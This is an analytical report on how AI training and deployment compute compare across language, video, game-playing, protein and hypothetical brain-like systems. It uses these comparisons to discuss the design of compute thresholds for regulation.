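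In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast can last only while the amount of compute is small. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, a single tenfold increase makes the two equal, and the developer then needs additional chips to continue.

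xAI seems to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord cites a report that the company used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and puts the amount at approximately 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures don't fit well with Epoch AI's total of 5 × 10²⁶ for the whole of Grok 4's training, half of which would be 2.5 × 10²⁶. The difference may be a matter of units. If xAI's two phases took equal chip time, and the chips ran at a third of the utilisation during reinforcement learning, that phase would account for a quarter of the operations, or about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. "Half the compute" and "a quarter of the FLOP" could then both be correct descriptions of Grok 4. A regulator that wants to know how large reinforcement learning has become needs to ask for it in FLOP.

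These shares describe models from 2024 and 2025. Given the trend, they are more likely to be too low than too high for late 2026.

Total training compute can fall even when a developer does more reinforcement learning. OpenAI has usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought this break in the trend would probably not last, since OpenAI was still adding chips.

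The change also makes it harder to separate training from inference. In the earlier example of a developer that keeps one attempt in ten, generating text took 77% of the compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning makes up half of a model's training compute, then nearly 40% of that training compute is inference. Generating synthetic data adds more. Epoch AI estimates that for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1. A company's chips can therefore spend a lot of time running models for purposes other than serving customers.

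### Where a whole company's compute goes

Spending records show how these stages add up across a company, although dollars are only a rough guide to FLOP. Most published breakdowns divide spending into research and development (R&D), which includes the final training runs, and serving customers.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on final training runs. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For these two, Denain and Wu converted the training compute of released models into chip-hours, using an assumed utilisation, and multiplied by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. To allow for the delay between training and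 release, they matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later.

| Company and period | Compute spending on R&D | Compute spending on serving | Final runs as a share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | Less than on R&D | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of all compute | About half of all compute | Not estimated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Not estimated |
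| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third of $8.9 billion | Not estimated |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | Not estimated | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | Not estimated | 12.3% |

At all three companies with an estimate, most R&D spending went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models rather than final training runs. The exact share spent on final runs is uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's R&D figure covers fees to outside cloud providers but not the company's own hardware, so its true share may be lower.

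Final training runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because they keep chips much busier than experiments do. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, during which a company pays for chips that are doing little arithmetic.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend more of their budget on final training runs, because they can copy what already works and skip the experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If they are right, the first company to reach a given capability pays for the experiments, and later companies can reach it for much less.

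Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving models to users in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute spending, they used about 5% of the company's compute in 2025, and serving used about ten times as much.

Anthropic seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that serving took 40% of Anthropic's compute spending. They rest on press reports of a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, and on the assumption that the remaining 60% of revenue all paid for inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share for the first half of 2026 at less than a third. Some of the drop may come from Epoch AI's assumption, since the cost of providing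 a service normally includes more than compute. Still, the share didn't rise sharply, even though Anthropic was gaining customers quickly.

Deployment's share may not stay low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, so each chip that a developer keeps for research costs it more and more in lost sales. Budgets are growing fast enough to hide some of this conflict between research and sales. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

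Final training runs have become small relative to the total compute of the companies that carry them out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's superintelligence lab each had roughly a million or more. At 35% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in about ten days. They could not do so in practice, because they are spread over many sites and mostly used for other work. But a rule based only on the size of single training runs leaves nearly all of that capacity unregulated, which is one reason some people would rather limit a company's total research compute.

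### How many copies can the training chips run?

After pre-training ends, the chips used for it can do other work, including running the new model. The number of copies they can run can be calculated with the same arithmetic as the break-even rule.

The imaginary model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If pre-training lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips performed about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on average. At 35% utilisation, that is the work of some 4,000 H100s. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each one, or 10¹³ FLOP/s. Dividing the first speed by the second gives about 139,000 copies. In general,

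copies = 3D / (training time × tokens per second)

with the training time in seconds. The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model needs more chips to train and more chips to run, in the same proportion. What counts is how much data the model learned from and how quickly the developer got through it. Training on more data therefore increases the number of copies in two ways. A company that trains a small model for longer gets one that is cheaper to run, and if it wants to finish in the same 100 days, it needs enough chips to get through the extra tokens.

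Fifty tokens is nearly 40 words, so each copy writes many times faster than a person can type. Together the copies would produce 600 billion tokens a day, or 60 trillion in 100 days, which is three times the size of the training data.

The real number of copies is lower because the calculation assumes that chips are as efficient when generating text as they were during training. To produce one token, chips have to fetch all the active parameters from memory. Serving many requests at once reduces the fetching per token, since the chips can use each parameter for every request in the batch before fetching the next. But each request also needs its own record of the text so far, which takes up memory and limits batch size. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. If the imaginary model's pre-training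 achieved 35%, their range for reinforcement learning would cut the 139,000 copies to between 20,000 and 79,000. The appendix to the same article uses 1% to 10%, which would leave 4,000 to 40,000. Long documents reduce the number further because attention requires more computation.

Epoch AI found that as hardware improved, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

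Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. The imaginary model's 4,000 chips could run far fewer, but 4,000 is a small number of chips by current standards. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 to run this model, it could have run about 17 million copies, even at 10% utilisation.

Ord calls the number a key parameter for AI governance because it determines how much a new model can do soon after training ends, which matters for safety. Within days of training a dangerous model, its developer could have tens of thousands of copies at work, all with the same flaws, so regulators may not have time to study it as a single system in a laboratory. If the model is good at AI research, the developer has an obvious reason to use the copies for that, and the required wait in California's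 SB 27 is aimed at this use. Someone who steals the model's parameters would find it harder to run many copies, because they would also need thousands of chips.

Copies of a model are not equivalent to human workers. Many research problems don't go faster with 100,000 people on them, and copies that make the same mistakes are poor at checking one another. The number of copies also depends on how much inference the model uses on each task. If a developer gets its best results by using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once, as Ord notes. For the imaginary model, that would mean about 1,400 instead of 139,000, and any loss of utilisation would reduce the number further.

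## How do other kinds of AI system divide their compute?

For a language model, serving users has taken as much compute as pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The break-even point for other systems can also be found by dividing training compute by the compute needed for one unit of output, such as a move in a game, a video clip or an amino acid in a protein. These units differ too much in size for the break-even points to be compared directly.

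### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have far fewer active parameters than total parameters. If such a model has s shared parameters and n experts with e parameters each, and every token passes through k experts, then

total parameters = s + ne

active parameters = s + ke

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters for Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral. Each token uses two of the eight experts. The other six contain the 34 billion inactive parameters, so each expert has about 5.7 billion, and every token uses the remaining 1.7 billion.

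Mixtral needs about 26 billion FLOP per token, instead of the 94 billion it would need if it used every parameter, because compute depends only on the active ones. The chips still have to hold all 47 billion parameters in memory in case a token needs them. According to the same guide, Mixtral matched Llama 2 70B, a dense model that needs 140 billion FLOP per token. A developer who uses experts can usually get a better model from the same number of FLOP, and so a better model below any given threshold.

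Newer designs use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token. *EMO* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. Training it on 1.05 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fourteenth of what a dense model of the same total size would have needed.

A mixture-of-experts design doesn't change the balance between training and deployment compute, because it reduces both by the same factor. Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model, uses eleven times as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. But the two were trained on similar amounts of text, so their deployment compute matches their training compute after a similar number of tokens, about 47 trillion for Llama and 44 trillion for DeepSeek-V3.

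### Models with a constant cost per token

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer. A recurrent model avoids this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updating it with every token. State-space models such as Mamba (2023) also keep a fixed-size summary, but unlike older recurrent models, they can process a whole training text in parallel.

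Under the counting formulas in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, an attention layer with 32 heads that represents each token by 4,096 numbers needs 134 million FLOP per token, plus 16,384 FLOP for each token of context. A layer of the same width in an LSTM, a common older recurrent design, needs 268 million FLOP per token regardless of context length. The two layers need the same compute at 8,192 tokens of context, and the attention layer needs more than eight times as much at 131,072.

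Developers do most of their training on fairly short texts, so this saving barely reduces a model's training compute. It mainly reduces deployment compute, for example when an agent works through a long set of documents. Two models with equal training compute could therefore differ severalfold in the compute they use on long tasks. However, a model that relies on a fixed-size summary may lose details that attention could have retrieved.

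### Images and video

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture or a video in small steps. At each step the whole network runs, estimates the remaining noise and removes some of it. Many models run twice per step, once with the user's prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the result follows the prompt more closely. With 50 steps, a common setting, these models need 100 passes through the network for one output.

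Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, timed several open video models on an H100 chip. The small version of Wan2.1, with 1.3 billion parameters, took 410 seconds to make a clip of about five seconds. At the 46% utilisation they found, the clip used 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A language model with 100 billion active parameters could process about 900,000 tokens with the same compute.

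The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter underestimates the compute needed by a factor of about nine. Wan2.1 divides the clip into 76,500 tokens, so the rule gives 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for 100 passes. Most of the difference comes from attention, which compares every token in the clip with every other.

Compute grows in proportion to the number of steps but faster than the number of tokens. Delavande and colleagues describe its growth with resolution and length as quadratic, a rate that very large clips approach. Growth is slower at ordinary sizes. In *Back to Pixels* (2026), doubling the resolution quadrupled a standard video model's tokens and multiplied its FLOP by 6.9.

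A video model's size is a poor guide to how much compute it uses per video. *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) counts 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per video for a version of Wan 2.2 with 5 billion parameters, far less than the smaller Wan2.1 used. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that CogVideoX 1.5, a 5-billion-parameter model, used more energy per video than a 14-billion-parameter one, largely because it worked at a higher resolution. After training a model, developers can also reduce the number of steps it takes to generate a video. The method in *Anchored Video Generation* first makes a still image of the scene and then needs only 15 steps to animate it.

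The European Commission gives the example of an image generator trained with about 10²³ FLOP. If training Wan2.1 had taken that much compute, generating about 550,000 clips would take the same amount. A service that made 100,000 clips a day would reach that number in less than a week.

### Games learned by self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is a clear example of a system that spends its training compute on running itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned Go from the rules alone. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then follows promising moves, runs the network on each new position it reaches, and uses the results to choose what to explore next. After 1,600 such simulations, the program chooses a move based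 on how often the search tried each one.

The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's move and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

The full version played 29 million games against itself over about 40 days. Assuming 200 moves a game, that is 5.8 billion moves. At the 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move that Erben and colleagues give, self-play took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Updating the network on 6.3 billion positions took about a five-hundredth as much compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists around 2,000 of Google's TPU chips for generating games and 64 graphics chips for training the network.

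Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into choosing moves, so its deployment compute would match its training compute only once it had played as many moves as it did in training. That would take another 29 million games at the same search depth. Nobody needed that many games from it, so training used more compute than deployment.

AlphaGo Zero also relies heavily on search when it plays. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, its network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. With the same training compute and five seconds of search per move, it scored 5,185 and was the strongest program in the tournament.

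The method's successor AlphaZero learned other games as well as Go, and *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours.

Even at the same game, a program trained with more compute can lose to one trained with less. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo, a superhuman program also trained by self-play, took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days to train, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP at 30% utilisation. The researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute won 94% of its games against KataGo. The final version took 14% of KataGo's training compute but less than 2% as many training games, because late in training it played against a KataGo that searched more deeply, so each game took more compute. The number of training games is therefore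 a poor measure of training compute.

### Proteins and DNA

Many biological models work much like language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters, and a model can learn to predict hidden letters the way a language model predicts words. Other models do the same with DNA. Researchers use these models to predict a protein's shape, judge the effect of a mutation or design new proteins.

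These models are small compared with language models. The largest in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which covers models up to early 2024, is xTrimoPGLM-100B. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained this 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion protein tokens in 2023, using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That would cost about $600,000 at Grok 4's price per operation. Deployment would use as much compute as training once the model had processed 3 trillion amino acids, or 10 billion proteins of 300 amino acids each. That is more than the roughly 7 billion distinct sequences that Epoch AI counted in the main public databases, so training is likely to account for most of the compute a model like this ever uses.

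President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", compared with a general threshold of 10²⁶. The order does not include a reason for the lower figure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the worry behind it, warning that biological design tools could help someone design new pathogens or toxins, or alter a dangerous sequence so that DNA suppliers' screening would miss it.

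The general threshold would not have addressed that risk, because it was more than 160 times the compute used to train the largest biological model. A general language model trains on text about many subjects, while a protein model trains only on proteins, so the same number of FLOP can produce much more biological skill in the protein model. The order's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP covered xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of that threshold.

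A run at the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP costs around $100,000 at Grok 4's price, which a university can easily afford, so the usual assurance that compute thresholds spare academic researchers doesn't apply. The lower threshold also covers only models trained "primarily" on biological data. Epoch AI points out that Meta's Galactica-120B took more than 10²³ FLOP and included protein and DNA databases in its training data, but probably wasn't covered because most of its data was something else. A general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could have every known protein sequence in its training data and still not count as biological.

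Growth in compute may matter less for biological models than for language models. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that biological models' training compute had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Villalobos and Atanasov, who examined more than 360 models for the same institute in 2025, reported that most of the growth came between 2017 and 2021 and that it then slowed. They also found that fewer than 3% of the models had any safeguards against misuse, although the most capable ones tended to have more. Most developers in the 2024 analysis had published their models' parameters, so a threshold that applies only to new training runs would not cover many models already in circulation.

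### Could a brain-like AI need very little compute?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a future kind of AI to learn with far less compute than any of these existing systems. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that large language models will not lead to superintelligence and that a different method, closer to the brain's, eventually will. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch could take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

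The main evidence is the human brain. It learns language, science and business without anyone redesigning it for each, and its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. Byrnes thinks that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and that researchers could discover and copy it.

The numbers come mostly from an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, or connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. Counting one FLOP per signal gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the speed of a high-end gaming card. Byrnes considers even this generous, because a program could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of imitating neurons. Imitating neurons would be a very slow way to run it, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator is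 a very slow way to multiply two numbers.

A person who becomes a competent engineer at 20 has used about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of engineering takes. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by the researcher Holden Karnofsky that training might take several hundred million times as much compute as running one copy for a year. If brain-like AI had the human ratio, training it would take 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the executive order's biological threshold.

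That calculation doesn't quite support the fastest scenario. One gaming card would need more than 20 years to do as much computation as a human upbringing. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, but even at full speed those chips would perform only 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in that time. The AI would have to learn from about a fifth of the computation in a human upbringing. That may be possible, since children spend much of their time on things other than learning engineering, but it is an additional assumption.

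The estimate for the brain is also much disputed. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* collected figures from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. Over 18 years, the lowest gives 1.7 × 10²² FLOP and the median 6 × 10²⁶, more than it took to train Grok 4. The higher figures assume a detailed simulation of neurons or their chemistry, which Byrnes says nobody would need. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems, which gives Byrnes's view some support. But brains and chips use very different amounts of energy per operation, so that doesn't settle how many operations learning takes.

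Critics have raised other objections, many of them in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. One is that a child doesn't really start from scratch, because evolution shaped the brain over far longer than one lifetime. Byrnes replies that the genome is too small to hold much learned knowledge, and that a small team could find the settings evolution found. Another commenter notes that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Byrnes would answer that these are all minor variations on the transformer compared with the brain.

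The critic with the most detailed objection accepts that a method needing little compute may exist, but denies that it would arrive suddenly. Early versions would be inefficient, and someone with a large cluster would make them work more than a year before anyone could do it on a gaming card. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would look unimpressive until it was nearly complete, and compares it to AlphaZero, which took little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. The critic estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training that this step takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Nobody knows whether a board game is a good model for brain-like systems, but if the same ratio held for one that reached human level with 6 × 10²² FLOP, a strongly superhuman version would take between 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and might cross the EU's threshold.

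Language models have gone further than Byrnes expected. In the 2025 essay, Byrnes predicted that they would remain a research tool like a search engine or a code editor, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved however much money was spent on it. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. This is evidence against Byrnes's view of language models, but it doesn't show that the brain's method needs a lot of compute, and strong AI mathematicians might help somebody find that method sooner.

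### One number for every kind of system

The table compares the systems. The ratio is the amount of output at which deployment has used as much compute as training. Most figures are calculated from the sources named.

| System and date | Training FLOP | FLOP per unit of output | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, dense (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹¹ per token | 47 trillion tokens | Erben and colleagues |
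| DeepSeek-V3, mixture of experts (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ per token | 44 trillion tokens | DeepSeek |
| EMO, mixture of experts (2026) | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁹ per token | 3.2 trillion tokens | *EMO* |
| Recurrent or state-space model | About 6ND | About 2N per token, at any length | About 3D tokens | Epoch AI |
| Wan2.1, video diffusion (2025) | Not estimated | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ per clip | Not estimated | Delavande and colleagues |
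| AlphaGo Zero, self-play (2017) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10¹³ per move | 5.8 billion moves | Silver and colleagues; Erben and colleagues |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, proteins (2023) | 6 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹¹ per amino acid | 3 trillion amino acids | Epoch AI |
| Brain-like AI (hypothetical) | 6 × 10²² | 10¹⁴ per second | 20 years of work | *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* |

AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, and xTrimoPGLM-100B, which can help design proteins, used amounts of training compute within a factor of two of each other. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for every kind of system would exclude both, while a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover both, along with any language model that cost more than about $100,000 to train. A regulator concerned about pathogens therefore needs a lower threshold for biological models, and has to define which models count as biological.

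For some systems, training compute is the wrong thing to measure, wherever the threshold is set. A video generator used for fraud does more damage the more clips it makes, so its number of users may be a more informative measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a threshold that suits the policy's aim, and being ready to change what is measured as well as the threshold's value.

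Neither remedy would help much with brain-like AI if Byrnes is right about its cost. A threshold of 10²² FLOP would cover training runs that use as little as about $10,000 of computing, and Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train such a system once the method is known. Monitoring large data centres would miss most of them, which is an even greater problem for a training ceiling than for a filter. The chips used for a two-week training run of 6 × 10²² FLOP could run only about 500 copies of the system at human speed, far fewer than the number of copies of a large language model that its training chips could run. But each copy would need no more than a gaming graphics card, and people already own a great many of those.

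## Can computation at deployment replace computation in training?

AlphaGo Zero played Go far better when it searched ahead than when its network chose moves directly, with the same training. Language models can also do better when they use more compute to answer, a practice researchers call inference scaling. If extra inference could make up for a smaller training run, a developer could train a model below a legal compute threshold and still get the performance of one above it.

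### Four ways to use more inference

The simplest way to use more computation at deployment is to have the model reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text it works from. The model can break a problem into parts, notice a mistake and try something else.

Another method is to make many attempts and choose the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

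1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99%. Somebody still has to find the right answer among them. This is easy when automatic tests can check a computer program or software can check a proof. For a medical diagnosis, another model may have to judge the attempts, and it may choose badly. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts don't help.

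In search, a model generates partial solutions, a second model, called a verifier, scores them, and the system continues only the promising ones. In a team of agents, one copy of a model divides a task among other copies, which can run code, look things up and check one another's work. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that one such task can take hundreds of model calls.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods of using compute at deployment on eight open models, which generated over 30 billion tokens. No method was best for every model and every level of difficulty.

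### Exchange rates up to 2024

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) was the first careful measurement of how far deployment compute can replace training compute. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 models to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the size of the search before each move from 1 position to 512. A model with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move.

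The result surprised Jones, who had thought of compute used during play as much cheaper than training compute and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. Jones suggested that this is possible because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson looked for similar exchange rates in other systems. They fitted curves to results for several techniques and estimated how much extra inference would make up for a smaller training run.

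| Kind of task | Cut in training compute | Extra inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or easier subtasks | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

The last row, which applies to coding and formal mathematics, is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, further attempts eventually stopped helping. They also found that the trade-off in Hex disappeared as the models approached perfect play.

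*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using the same total compute. The first gave extra inference on high-school competition problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned to revise its answers or check its steps. The second used a model with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data, and no extra inference.

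How much extra inference the small model can afford depends on how much use the models will get. Let M be the ratio of their sizes, and R the number of tokens generated in deployment divided by the number of training tokens. The two models use equal total compute if the small one multiplies its inference by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

With M at 14 and R at 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times as much inference. With R at 22, it can use only 16 times as much, because the compute saved in training is spread over many more answers.

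Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 tries. On the easy and middle levels, and when R was low, extra inference was usually the better use of compute. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model did better.

With a good verifier, the gap in size can be much greater. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. But the verifier is also a trained model, and the 1 billion figure doesn't include its parameters.

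*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the Chinchilla formula with a mathematical model of repeated attempts. It finds that developers who expect to make many attempts per question should train a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

### An analysis of reasoning models

The experiments up to 2024 came before developers used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla looked at newer models, using benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main comparison covers four tests: science questions (GPQA-Diamond), a mathematics contest (AIME 2025), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning about long documents.

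Ruiloba Portilla divided the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each. For models from every half-year, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and their scores generally levelled off at higher token counts.

Models trained with more compute also needed fewer tokens. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for each order of magnitude less training. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude.

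Deployment FLOP may increase by less than the number of tokens, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating fourteen times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many FLOP.

The plateaus are weaker evidence than they look. Each curve joins results from different models, without controlling how much each one wrote, so it doesn't show how one model would respond to a larger budget. Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, the method that could replace the most training compute in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates.

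A comparison of two open models that OpenAI released on the same day avoids some of these problems. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 5.1 billion active parameters to gpt-oss-20b's 3.6 billion and took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as fast with extra tokens. But on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

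The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests, much as Snell and colleagues had found. Each rate of improvement is based on only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios could easily change. But the pattern matters for regulation because the tasks that worry regulators most tend to be hard.

### Much larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested what models do with more tokens. The researchers work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They studied 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though not every model took every test. On five of the seven benchmarks, a model could submit an answer, revise it or start again up to 999 times.

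| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

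The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The other two benchmarks tested hacking. On one of them, a set of 71 exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

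These scores are somewhat generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even when it had no way to identify the correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. A user who can't check the answers would gain less.

Newer models also made better use of one long attempt. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse when the same budget was split across ten short attempts. This suggests that running a weaker model many times is a poor replacement for a model that can work steadily on a long problem.

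AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the length of hacking tasks by how long they would take a person. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a reason not to read such results as extra inference replacing training. Longer tasks need more tokens for the same reason they take people more hours. Redwood Research would use the term "inference scaling" only when the gain comes from spending more on the model relative to what a person would cost for the same task.

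By that standard, recent progress has depended little on inference scaling. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the length of tasks models can complete still doubles about every three months when spending on each task is capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

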